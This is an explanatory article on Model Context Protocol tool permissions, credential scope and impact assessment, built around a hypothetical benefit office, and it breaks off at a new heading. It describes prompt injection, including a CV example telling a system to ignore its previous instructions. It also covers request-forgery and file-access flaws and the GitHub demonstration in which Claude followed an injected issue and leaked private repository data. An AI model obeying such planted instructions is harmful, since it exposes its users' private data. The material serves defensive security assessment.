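# Model Context Protocol tool permissions: what an AI system can reach, and when to redo its impact assessment

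## What the Model Context Protocol is and how it gives an AI system access

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools, such as a program that searches a database, reads a file or sends an email. A language model on its own only produces text. Once someone uses the protocol to connect it to an organisation's systems, it can look things up and make changes there, so its effects on people depend on those connections as well as on the model. Each connection also gives an attacker something more to exploit. The person responsible for such a system needs to know what it can reach and notice when a new tool or a broader credential has made an earlier assessment of whom it might harm out of date.

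A hypothetical housing-benefit office gives its caseworkers an AI assistant to help with claims. The Model Context Protocol sets the format of the messages. According to the project's own overview, how to use the model and manage incoming information is up to each application. Through the tools it connects and the credentials it gives them, the office, not the protocol, determines whether the assistant can read one claimant's file or everyone's, and whether it can change a payment.

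### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

A *host* is the application that runs the AI model and controls which tools the model may see and call. The benefit office's assistant is a host, and so is Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to an AI system through the protocol. It can run in a data centre or on the user's own computer. A *tool* is a named operation, such as reading a file or sending an email, that the model can request. The host creates a separate component, called a *client*, to communicate with each server, so a host with three servers runs three clients.

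Servers can also offer *resources*, which are data for the application to read, and *prompts*, which are ready-made templates. Since autumn 2026, some have also supplied *skills*, a feature still in beta. Skills are written guidance on how to do a kind of work, which the model loads when it needs it. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」* reports that skills update with the server and the user installs nothing. The guidance a model follows can therefore change without anyone at the benefit office changing the assistant.

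The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the official specification, gives the host most of the responsibility. The host enforces security policy, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. Servers should receive only the information they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This separation is limited because the model reads the results from every server and can copy text from one server's result into a request to another. The protocol gives a mail server no way to check whether the words in a message came from a caseworker or from a document that another server supplied.

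### One request from start to finish

Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant whether a claimant has sent in a tenancy agreement. The client first needs to know which tools exist, so it sends the server a `tools/list` request (or reuses a recent answer). Messages travel as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
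    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "read_case_file",
        "description": "Return the file for one housing-benefit case",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "case_id": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["case_id"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The description is written in ordinary language for the model to read. The input schema specifies which arguments the tool takes, here a single case number. Under the last two fields, the client may treat the list as fresh for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), and shared intermediaries may not store it.

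The host then places the tool definitions in front of the model together with the caseworker's question. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the specification page on this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled": the model itself picks a tool and fills in the arguments, going by the conversation so far. No programmer has written a rule that a question about tenancy agreements leads to this call. When the model has chosen, the client sends a `tools/call` request:

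```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_case_file",
    "arguments": { "case_id": "HB-1042" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "benefits-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
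  }
}
```

The server looks up the case in the office's database and returns a result containing the file's content and an `isError` field that shows whether the operation failed. The host adds the result to the conversation. The model may then answer the caseworker or request another call first. One question often leads to several calls. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help preparing for a meeting. The assistant may check the calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and read documents from Google Drive.

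A server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a missing detail or the user's confirmation, before it completes the call. The client collects the input and resends the original request with that input attached.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation of operations. Both points use "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation, rather than "MUST", which marks a requirement, so a host that runs every call without asking anyone can still conform to the protocol. Servers can also describe their own tools with labels called tool annotations, such as "read-only". Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a tool wrongly labelled "read-only" can still change data.

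### Origin, spread and the version of July 2026

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which released it as open source on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explained that the protocol was needed because every new data source required its own custom connection to every AI application. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could mean a thousand separate integrations. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements the standard once, for a total of 110 implementations. The first release included ready-made servers for several systems, including Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database.

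Anthropic alone managed the protocol until December 2025. That month the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source projects, set up a new body for the protocol and related projects, with founding contributions from Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

Use has grown very fast since. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the official development kits (the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers) in the thirty days to 23 November 2026. A year earlier, the monthly figure was a little over 90 million. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. The official registry listed 64,935 servers on 15 November 2026, up from close to 2,000 a year before, according to the tracker in *The Complete Guide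 to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), but a listing does not show that anyone runs the server.

Counts of actual tool calls are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Anthropic's Claude was already handling more than 1.2 billion calls a month in early 2026, according to ITmedia's report from a conference in Japan, *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many calls in August 2026 as in January.

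The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. Under earlier versions, the client and server first exchanged opening messages, and the server could then keep a *session*, a record of the connection that later requests referred to. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of both. Every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities in the `_meta` field, shown in the example above. A client can use a new request, `server/discover`, to find out what a server supports before doing anything else.

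The main motive was capacity, according to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. When no request depends on an earlier one, any copy of a busy server can answer it. A server that needs memory between calls, say for a half-finished form, now gives the model an explicit reference number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that this number does not itself grant access, so a server that identifies its callers should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

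The new version no longer allows a server's tool list to vary between connections, but it does allow the list to vary with the authorization that a request carries. A manager and a trainee at the benefit office could send the same request to the same server and receive different lists, both correct. A tool list collected under one login is therefore not proof of what the assistant can call under another.

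### Tools, permissions and namespaces

The tool list shows which operations the model can request, but that is only part of what an AI system has access to. Neither of the JSON messages above, for example, shows what the database account behind `read_case_file` can do. A *permission* is what an identity may do: read, create, change, delete, send or run. The identity can be a person's account or a service account, which belongs to a program, and the server proves it with a credential such as a password, key or access token. A *namespace* is a named region of systems or data in which those permissions hold.

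In the benefit office, suppose the server logs in to the council's database with an old service account that may read and change records, and that the account covers council-tax records as well as housing-benefit cases. The model sees one tool, for reading one case. The credential behind it is good for far more. Each of the three can change while the other two stay as they were:

| | What it determines | In the example | A change to this alone |
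|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which operations the model can request | Read one case file | The supplier adds a tool for correcting an address |
| Permissions | What the account may do | Read and change records | An administrator grants the account the right to delete |
| Namespaces | Where the account may do it | Housing-benefit cases and council-tax records | An administrator opens the payments database to the account |

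Someone watching only the tool list would notice the first change and miss the others. Hiding a tool from the model does not reduce what its credential permits, so a bug in the server, or another tool that uses the same login, can still use that access. If a permission is removed instead, the tool may stay on the list, but calls that need the permission fail. The specification requires servers to implement proper access controls, so the protection depends on how well each server's developer has implemented them and how narrowly the office has limited the credential.

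Credentials often allow more access than the task needs, partly because MCP authorization is designed for a person who approves access in a browser, usually by granting scopes (named permissions that an access token carries). According to the August roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, some of them for a user who is not present. The maintainers want a standard way for servers to recognise such agents, in place of "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens". Until that exists, an assistant that works overnight may well be using a key that somebody copied into a settings file months ago.

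An AI system's *reach* is all the namespaces that its tool calls can read or affect, directly or through other systems. Indirect reach is easy to overlook. If the assistant can change a claimant's recorded rent, and a nightly program recalculates payments from the recorded rent, the payment system is within the assistant's reach even though it isn't mentioned in any tool.

Engineers use the word *namespace* in at least three senses. The first is a prefix on a tool's name. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the specification recommends that the host tell them apart, for instance as `cases.search` and `mail.search`. The prefix prevents mix-ups but provides no protection. The second is a region of data, such as a database schema, a directory tree, a code repository, or the part of a shared service that belongs to one customer, which engineers call a tenant. The third comes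 from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, which divides a group of machines into named namespaces so that administrators can set permissions for each separately. By default, Kubernetes does not stop programs in one namespace from contacting programs in another. From here on, *namespace* means a region of systems or data, regardless of which product defines it. This includes Kubernetes namespaces but not prefixes on tool names.

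### How authority ends up in the wrong hands

Three terms from computer security describe what goes wrong when a program has more authority than its task requires. *Ambient authority* is authority that a program has because of the account or machine it runs on, without a grant for the particular action. If a caseworker starts a file-reading server on an office laptop, the server normally runs under the caseworker's account and can open every file that the caseworker can. The office may have meant the server to read only one folder of application forms, but the operating system checks the account's permissions and also lets the server open a personnel letter in the next folder.

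A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Engineers there gave a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write anywhere in its own directory so that it could record statistics in a file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

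Hardy traces the fault to a program that acted for both the company and the user but could not indicate whose authority it was using to open a given file. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that a file name alone is never enough. The story also bears on reassessment, because the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when someone widened the compiler's permissions. To discover this in advance, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

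*Prompt injection* occurs when a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if they came from the user. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter's software may follow that line instead of evaluating it as part of the CV.

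Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and predict what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a small piece of text. The agency contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack because a database can accept the command and the user's data separately. The agency thinks there may never be a complete defence against prompt injection. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions inside documents and build detectors for suspicious text, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection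 is not SQL injection* regards all such measures as adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

If the agency is right, an organisation has to plan for some injected instructions getting through. The harm they can do depends on the credentials the tools use. Instructions hidden in a claimant's uploaded bank statement could change records for every household in the district if the tools use the old service account, but could do little if they use an account that opens only that claimant's file.

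### What an impact assessment is

An *impact assessment* is a documented judgement of how an AI system may affect people, made before the system is used and kept up to date. Some organisations carry one out because a law requires it, others because their own policy does. It covers which groups the system may affect and how, how severe and likely any harm is, whether that harm can be put right, and what the organisation will do to prevent it.

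A security review covers how someone could gain access to a system or misuse it, and whether the defences hold. It overlaps with an impact assessment, since a leak of case files is a security failure that also harms claimants. But an impact assessment also covers harm that occurs when no one attacks the system and it works as its builders intended. Suppose the benefit office wants its assistant to suspend payments when documents are missing. Security reviewers might find the account's rights, login and logs all in order. Impact assessors would have to consider the tenant whose rent goes unpaid because a letter arrived late. They would check whether people who have difficulty reading the office's letters lose payments more often than others, how quickly a caseworker could reverse a mistaken suspension, and whether the claimant would know whom to call.

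An impact assessment's answers hold only for the access the assessors considered. If an assistant could only read case files and answer questions, assessors may reasonably have concluded that a caseworker would catch most errors before they affected a claimant. Once the assistant can suspend a payment by itself, that conclusion is no longer justified, even if the model and the software around it haven't changed.

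## Listing what the AI system can reach

An inventory of an AI system's access should record its *effective authority*, which is what the system can actually do given its tools, its credentials, the permissions of the programs that run the tools, and the network they run on. Tool names, descriptions and manuals give only its declared authority. The two often differ, so assessors who rely on declared authority may leave out people the system can affect.

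Suppose the benefit office has retired the old service account, which could also open council-tax records. Its assistant now has four tools on three servers. `search_cases` returns names and case numbers, and `read_case` returns a whole case file, including documents the applicant uploaded. Both can reach only the North district's 4,000 files. `search_policy` searches documents written by staff, and `draft_letter` saves a letter for a caseworker to review and send.

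The inventory covers six layers, in this order:

1. the tools that the servers expose
2. the identity and scopes behind each tool
3. the files and processes that each server can touch
4. the network destinations it can contact, including internal ones
5. the data namespaces and tenants it can read or change
6. the systems that it reaches through those systems

The order matters because nobody can look up an account's rights before knowing which account a tool uses.

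### The tools exposed

The tool list should come from the running servers, since a supplier's manual may describe another version. Whoever makes the inventory sends each server a `tools/list` request under every login the assistant uses. Long lists arrive in pages, so the client has to keep requesting them until none are left. Tools built into the host don't appear in any server's reply, so the host's settings need checking as well. A server's list of resources may also omit documents the assistant can read, because the Model Context Protocol specification allows a tool to return a link to an unlisted document.

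The number of tools is a poor measure of an AI system's authority. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, publishes an official MCP server. The directory Claude Marketplaces lists 80 tools for it, in an entry last updated on 8 June 2026, but a given installation may expose fewer. According to GitHub's documentation, only the toolsets for repositories, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) are on by default, and the setting `all` turns on every available toolset. Some toolsets exist only in the version that GitHub hosts itself.

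The number of tools can also fall without reducing what the model can do. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged `create_issue` and `update_issue` into `issue_write`, and merged three tools for adding, removing and reordering sub-issues into `sub_issue_write`. The two new tools can do everything the original five could. The model now chooses the operation with the `method` argument, so the inventory needs a line for each value that `method` accepts. Two weeks earlier, GitHub (2025) had described a similar change to its pull-request tools as a consolidation into "fewer, more powerful tools".

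A tool's name alone doesn't identify it, because the specification asks for unique names only within one server. Suppose the office's case server and policy server each had a tool called `search`, the first returning claimants' names and the second returning documents written by staff. A caseworker who asked about the rules on backdated claims might get a list of claimants. If someone had approved `search` for the staff documents, the host might apply that approval to the claimant search too. A log that recorded only `search` wouldn't show which tool had run.

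Two servers can offer tools with the same name and can also report the same server name, so the host should choose its own prefix to tell the tools apart. An attacker may cause a collision on purpose. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, lists name collisions among the ways to steer a model towards the wrong tool. It includes only threats that someone has carried out, in a laboratory or in real use. The inventory should therefore identify each tool by the server's address or launch command together with the tool's exact name, including capital letters, because the specification recommends treating `getUser` and `getuser` as different tools.

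### The identity and scopes behind each tool

A tool's description is the same for every user, but what the tool can reach depends on the credential it uses and the system that accepts it. The README (introductory file) for the June 2026 version of GitHub's server describes browsing and querying code "across any repository you have access to" (GitHub, 2026). That may be one project for a trainee and every project in the company for an administrator. The service that issued a token can usually show the token's scopes, and a database can list what an account may do with each table.

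Someone first has to find the credential. *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that the security company Astrix analysed 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% needed credentials. While 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Servers received 79% of the fixed keys through environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts, so those settings are a good place to look. Astrix analysed published code, so its figures don't show which keys organisations have put into their own installations, or how much access those keys give.

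A tool can use more than one credential. A company can run a single copy of GitHub's server for all its staff, with each request carrying the user's own token. If a request has no token, the server uses a personal access token from its own settings (GitHub, 2026). An inventory of the staff's tokens would miss this fallback token, which may well belong to an administrator.

Tokens can also carry scopes that nobody deliberately chose. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, when a server demands authorization without naming the scope it needs, the client asks for every scope the server publishes. The user sees the full list on the consent screen and may simply accept it. Some authorization services treat a scope such as `admin` as including `read`, so a token can permit more than its list of scopes suggests. The guidance also lists a mistake in which server developers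 change what a scope permits without renaming it, and the token then looks the same as before.

Logs can also show the wrong identity. Some servers take the token they receive from the client and pass it unchanged to the system behind them. The protocol forbids this, partly because that system's log may then show the request as coming from the wrong program. To find out which identity a server uses, the office should make a test call and compare the server's settings with the log of the system it calls.

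Some servers don't authenticate callers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites research by the company Knostic that found more than 1,800 such servers on the public internet. Anyone who can connect to one can use whatever access the server's own credential grants, so the inventory should note who else can call each server.

At the benefit office, `search_cases` and `read_case` log in with the same account. `search_cases` returns only names and case numbers, but the account can read the whole file. A flaw in `search_cases` could therefore expose everything that `read_case` can read.

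### Files and processes

A server running on a laptop or an office machine normally has access to every file its account can open, even if the tool's description mentions only "add files to the project". An assessor can work out what the server can actually reach from the launch command, the account that runs the process, that account's file permissions, and any sandbox that restricts the process further.

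A tool's effect can differ greatly from its description, as it did in Anthropic's own server for Git. Git records successive versions of the files in a project folder, called a repository. The server's `git_add` tool marks files for inclusion in the next version. Until a release in January 2026, it accepted paths that led out of the repository. One call could mark a private login key stored elsewhere on the machine, and a second call to show the pending changes would return the key's text. Both calls looked like ordinary Git work, although a careful user might have noticed the odd path.

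Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, found that flaw among others in a large study of servers' access to files. They call the problem *filesystem capability laundering* and define it by comparing two sets. For a tool *t*, Reach(*t*) contains every file that the tool can read or write when an attacker influences its arguments. B(*t*; *d*) contains the reading and writing that the tool's description justifies in a particular deployment *d*, such as one set up for a single project folder. The tool launders capability when

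Reach(*t*) ⊄ B(*t*; *d*)

The tool can read or write at least one file that its description and setup don't justify. For `git_add`, that file was the private key.

The team catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries, then excluded hosted services, copies, abandoned projects and servers whose code was unavailable, which left 7,222. The screening sample was 4,806 servers that started successfully and listed their tools. A language model sorted these into twelve categories by purpose and flagged any that seemed to take file paths, call file operations, or read or write files. It flagged 2,131 servers at least once. Of these, 787 were not in the file-system category, which is 16.4% of the screening sample and the study's headline figure.

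That figure is a share of the 4,806 screened servers, not of the whole catalogue, and it isn't a rate of vulnerability. A note-taking server that saves notes to disk would count towards it even while working as its users expect. The team had no independent labels to check this step against, so the error rate is unknown. The results show that a server's category is a poor guide to whether it accesses files, which is useful to know when making an inventory.

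Huang and colleagues then looked for actual flaws. They used a language model to review the servers' code and selected promising candidates. For each one, the system worked out which folders the tool should need and planted a fake credential outside them. It then made three runs:

- A malicious request without a sandbox had to return the planted credential.
- A normal request inside a sandbox, which allowed only the folders the tool should need, had to succeed.
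- The malicious request inside the same sandbox had to fail to return the credential.

The first run shows that the flaw is real, and the other two show that the tool can do its job without the extra access. The study confirmed 150 cases this way. In 136 of them the planted text appeared in the reply, and the other 14 were confirmed by different evidence, such as a change written to disk. Attackers would rarely need much skill, because 144 cases worked with a plain file path and only six needed the path wrapped inside a valid document. Each case pairs one tool with one sandbox policy, so a single server can account for several cases, and dividing 150 by the number of servers would not give a meaningful rate.

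The confirmed cases are strong evidence that such gaps exist in published servers, but the method can miss many of them, so a server without a finding may still have gaps. The study covers only servers that the team could install and run, and 97% of those used Node or Python. It did not systematically test whether tools could wrongly create, change or delete files. It could overlook access that never shows up in a reply, and it didn't search for flaws that need several tools together. A language model drafted the limits of what each tool should need, and the team did not measure how often those limits were correct.

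Organisations can run a similar check on their own servers. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a toolkit, mcp-sec-audit, for this purpose. Its static check searches the server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as a command that starts another program. Its dynamic check runs the server in an isolated container and sends it hostile inputs, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records the files the server opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes.

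The developers tried both checks on nine servers that other people had made vulnerable on purpose. The static check flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it doesn't yet support. The dynamic check flagged all nine, but the set contained no safe servers, so the test didn't measure how often that check raises a false alarm. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7, even though their faults were as different as outdated packages and a misleading name. The monitor may have been picking up activity that those servers have in common rather than the fault in each.

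In a separate test on 491 samples of tools with malicious instructions in their descriptions, the static rules matched 367, or 74.7%. The other 124 contained no explicit sign of a risky ability. An office can use the toolkit to quickly identify servers that can run commands or write files, which an inventory needs to record. But a server may have these abilities even if the toolkit doesn't flag them.

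Approvals need the same scrutiny, because an approval may cover more than the file the user saw. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test that the company Ox Security ran with Claude Code. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and received it without the user being asked again. According to the researchers' summary, Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented. An inventory that lists "user approves file access" should specify whether the user approves each file or the tool as a whole.

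### Network destinations

A tool description rarely mentions which machines the server contacts. The tool may only fetch a web page, but the program behind it can usually connect to anything the network allows. Firewall rules show what the server should be able to contact, but they may not work as written. Traffic logs show only what it has contacted so far. The best check is to attempt connections from the machine or container where the server runs.

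Internal addresses are the most important to list. Many organisations let programs inside the network use services without a login, assuming that outsiders can't connect. An attack called *server-side request forgery* gets around this by making a trusted program send the request. The target is often a cloud metadata service, which programs on a rented cloud machine use to look up the machine's settings and which only they can contact. On the large clouds its address is `169.254.169.254`, and it often returns working credentials.

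Attackers can exploit the protocol's login procedure, according to Model Context Protocol's security guidance. When a client connects to a server that requires a login, the server replies with an address where the client can read how to log in. A malicious server can give the metadata service's address instead. If the client follows it without checking, it requests the cloud machine's credentials, and details may leak to the attacker in a later error message. A simple check of the address may not prevent this, because the attacker can supply a harmless-looking address that redirects to an internal one, or a domain name that points to a safe address during the check and an internal one a moment later. The host therefore needs its own entry in this layer, separate from those for the servers.

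Servers have the same kind of flaw. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, five organisations fixed a request-forgery flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French state's digital agency DINUM and an Indonesian city. Since even large, well-known organisations had the flaw, an office shouldn't treat a supplier's size or reputation as a substitute for testing.

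Ox Security checked 5,095 server hostnames from three public registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nearly 16% led to machines outside the United States, including some in Russia and China. The protocol has no way to state a region, so a council that must keep claimants' data in its own country would have to look up each server's location. Even then, the council couldn't tell from the machine's location where the operator stores the data. More than 2% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere, and anyone could buy some of the expired names and impersonate the server.

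A tool can also send data to a hidden destination while doing its normal work. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently sent attackers a copy of every message. A network log would show only the expected traffic to an email service, so the inventory has to record where the messages went as well as which machine handled them. Arguments can also leak on the way to a legitimate server. A tool definition can instruct the client to copy chosen arguments into the headers of a web request, where network equipment along the route can read them. The specification advises developers not to do this with sensitive values, but they decide whether to follow that advice.

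### Data namespaces and tenants

For each account found in the second layer, the inventory records which data the account can reach. A tool described as "read one case" takes one case number at a time, but it might accept any case number in the city. The benefit office can find the actual limits by reading the access rules of the database or service that holds the data, then testing them. For example, it could use `read_case` to request a case in another district and check that the request is refused. It should then repeat the request directly to the database with the server's account, because the refusal may come from a check in the server's code that another tool or a bug could bypass.

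The protocol leaves access checks to each developer. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of how about 300 official servers communicate with the systems behind them. Using an automated tool with AI support, the researchers found vulnerabilities in three servers for widely used database products: Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. The flaws included unfiltered database queries, missing authentication, and data open to callers who had not logged in. The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The Doris server had a component that verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and checked every query, but the researchers still found a way to inject database commands. Documented access checks therefore need testing, and the review does not establish that the other servers are safe.

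When several organisations share one service, the supplier's code has to keep their data apart. That separation failed at Asana, which makes project management software. The company released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 as an optional trial feature. Asana's *MCP Server* page warned that the server was experimental and that users might encounter "bugs, errors, or unexpected results".

On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could have shown one customer's information to MCP server users at other customers. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice that the exposure "was not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems". Asana limited the exposure to the kinds of projects, tasks and other items that a user's own permissions covered. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, and believes the bug had been there since the release, about five weeks earlier.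 Asana estimated that the bug affected around 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), which lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) keeps copies of Asana's public status messages. The 5 June message described the outage only as "maintenance", and a message on 16 June mentioned a bug. Asana notified potentially affected customers that same day. The server returned on 17 June. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana had reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand. Asana also asked customers to check what they had recently accessed via the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else.

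Even a correct list of tools, accounts and scopes would not have revealed this fault to an Asana customer, because it was in code that only Asana could inspect. Customers can ask a supplier how its server checks the tenant on every call. They can also set up two test accounts in separate tenants and try to read one account's data through the other. This test would catch a plain failure of separation but might miss one that occurs only under unusual conditions. Asana has since replaced the trial server. According to Asana's guide to the new one, its tokens don't work anywhere else, which limits the damage from a stolen token but wouldn't by itself stop the server from mixing up tenants.

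Separation between users can also fail in the host. Shen and colleagues describe hosts that serve several users and let text from one user's session enter the model's input for another. Database rules would not stop this, because the first user was entitled to read the data. If caseworkers for two districts shared an assistant, the office would need to test the host for this leak, in addition to testing the servers.

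### Systems reached through other systems

The last layer covers where data goes beyond the systems that the servers contact directly. Doerrfeld cites a survey in which 58% of MCP server developers said they were wrapping an existing API. The service behind such a server may have its own accounts, stored data and connections to other services. The tool description usually covers only what the developer knows, which may not include what a particular customer has connected to the service.

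Finding out what the assistant can reach means asking the people who run each connected system and checking that system's list of scheduled jobs, automatic rules and outgoing connections. For everything the assistant can write, someone has to ask which program or person reads it next and what they do with it. For example, a nightly program may recalculate payments from recorded rents. For everything the assistant reads, someone should ask who can put text there, because outsiders may be able to write to a system that the office thinks of as internal.

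Tracing what the system can reach could go on indefinitely, so the office needs a rule for when to stop. One reasonable rule is to follow each path until it reaches a person who reviews the material before it has any effect, or a system that does nothing further with it. The inventory should record where each path stops, because a path that ends at a reviewer will continue if someone removes the review.

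### The benefit office's inventory

Applied to the benefit office, the six layers give the following starting state.

| Layer | Case server | Policy server | Letter server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | `search_cases`: returns names and case numbers. `read_case`: returns the whole file, including documents uploaded by applicants | `search_policy`: returns staff-written documents | `draft_letter`: saves a draft |
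| Identity and permissions | One service account for both tools; read only | Service account; read only | Service account; create drafts, not send them |
| Files and processes | Its own program folder; starts no other programs | Its own program folder; starts no other programs | Its own program folder; starts no other programs |
| Network destinations | Case database | Policy library | Letter system |
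| Namespaces | North district's 4,000 case files | Policy documents | Draft letters |
| Systems beyond | None | None | Claimants, after a caseworker reviews and sends the letter |

If an outside company runs the model, the host needs its own column, because everything the tools return also goes to that company.

Each entry should include a date and how someone established it, so that the office can compare later inventories with this one. "The supplier's manual lists the access as read-only" and "we tried to change a record and the database refused" both support the entry "read only", but the second is much better evidence. If nobody could check an entry, it should read "unknown", because the next assessor would take an empty cell to mean "none".

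## What an attacker can do with a combination of tools

If the benefit office's assistant can both read case files and send letters, an applicant may be able to use text in their own file to get it to post somebody else's details to them. This is possible because applicants write some of the text in the files, and the letters go to addresses outside the office. An assessor who checked the tools one at a time could reasonably approve each of them, since reading a case file and writing a letter are both ordinary office work, and might never ask who writes the documents in the files when approving the letter tool.

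Separate approvals fail in real products too. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security describes attacks on the default configurations of programming agents from three large AI vendors. The software around the model approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the command's output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged said, but together they leak secrets.

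The protocol does not prevent this, because the model can carry text from one server to another. The risk therefore depends on the whole set of tools connected to one host.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system:

- The system can read private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence.
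- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An attacker who cannot get text into the model's input cannot instruct it. A model without access to private data has none to leak, even if it reads hostile text. A model that cannot send data elsewhere can only repeat it to the user, who is already entitled to see it.

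The three are dangerous together because of prompt injection. Willison points out that a model cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. The model picks each tool based on the conversation so far, so hostile text in any tool's result can lead it to call any other tool, including one that sends data out.

A single email tool can meet all three conditions if it both reads and sends, because a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Data can also leave in a web request, in the address of an image that the host loads, or in a link that the user clicks. Vendors have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the specific route in their own product. But the protocol encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor is responsible for the combination.

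### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on GitHub's official MCP server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers connected the server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and ran it with Claude 4 Opus, which was very recent at the time.

The server acts with the user's own access, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The credential covered the whole account, so the assistant could read the private repositories as well as the public one. The untrusted text entered through an issue, a bug report or request that anybody on GitHub can file against a public repository. The researchers filed an issue containing instructions for the model, then played the owner and asked the assistant to look at the open issues.

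The model read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and wrote it into a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

The server in this chain carried out valid requests from an account entitled to make them, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls. The researchers used their own account for the demonstration and reported no success rate, so it proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it would work.

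A token that gave access only to the public repository would have stopped the leak. The owner had asked about issues in that repository, so the assistant could have done the job just as well. The model might still have followed the attacker's instructions, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private files. Removing permission to open pull requests would have been a weaker fix, because the model would still have had the private data in its input and might have leaked it another way, such as in a comment on the issue.

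Some owners need the assistant to work on private code as well. For them, Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits each session to one repository. Under that rule, a session that began with the public issues could not have opened the private files.

### Data left where the attacker can read it

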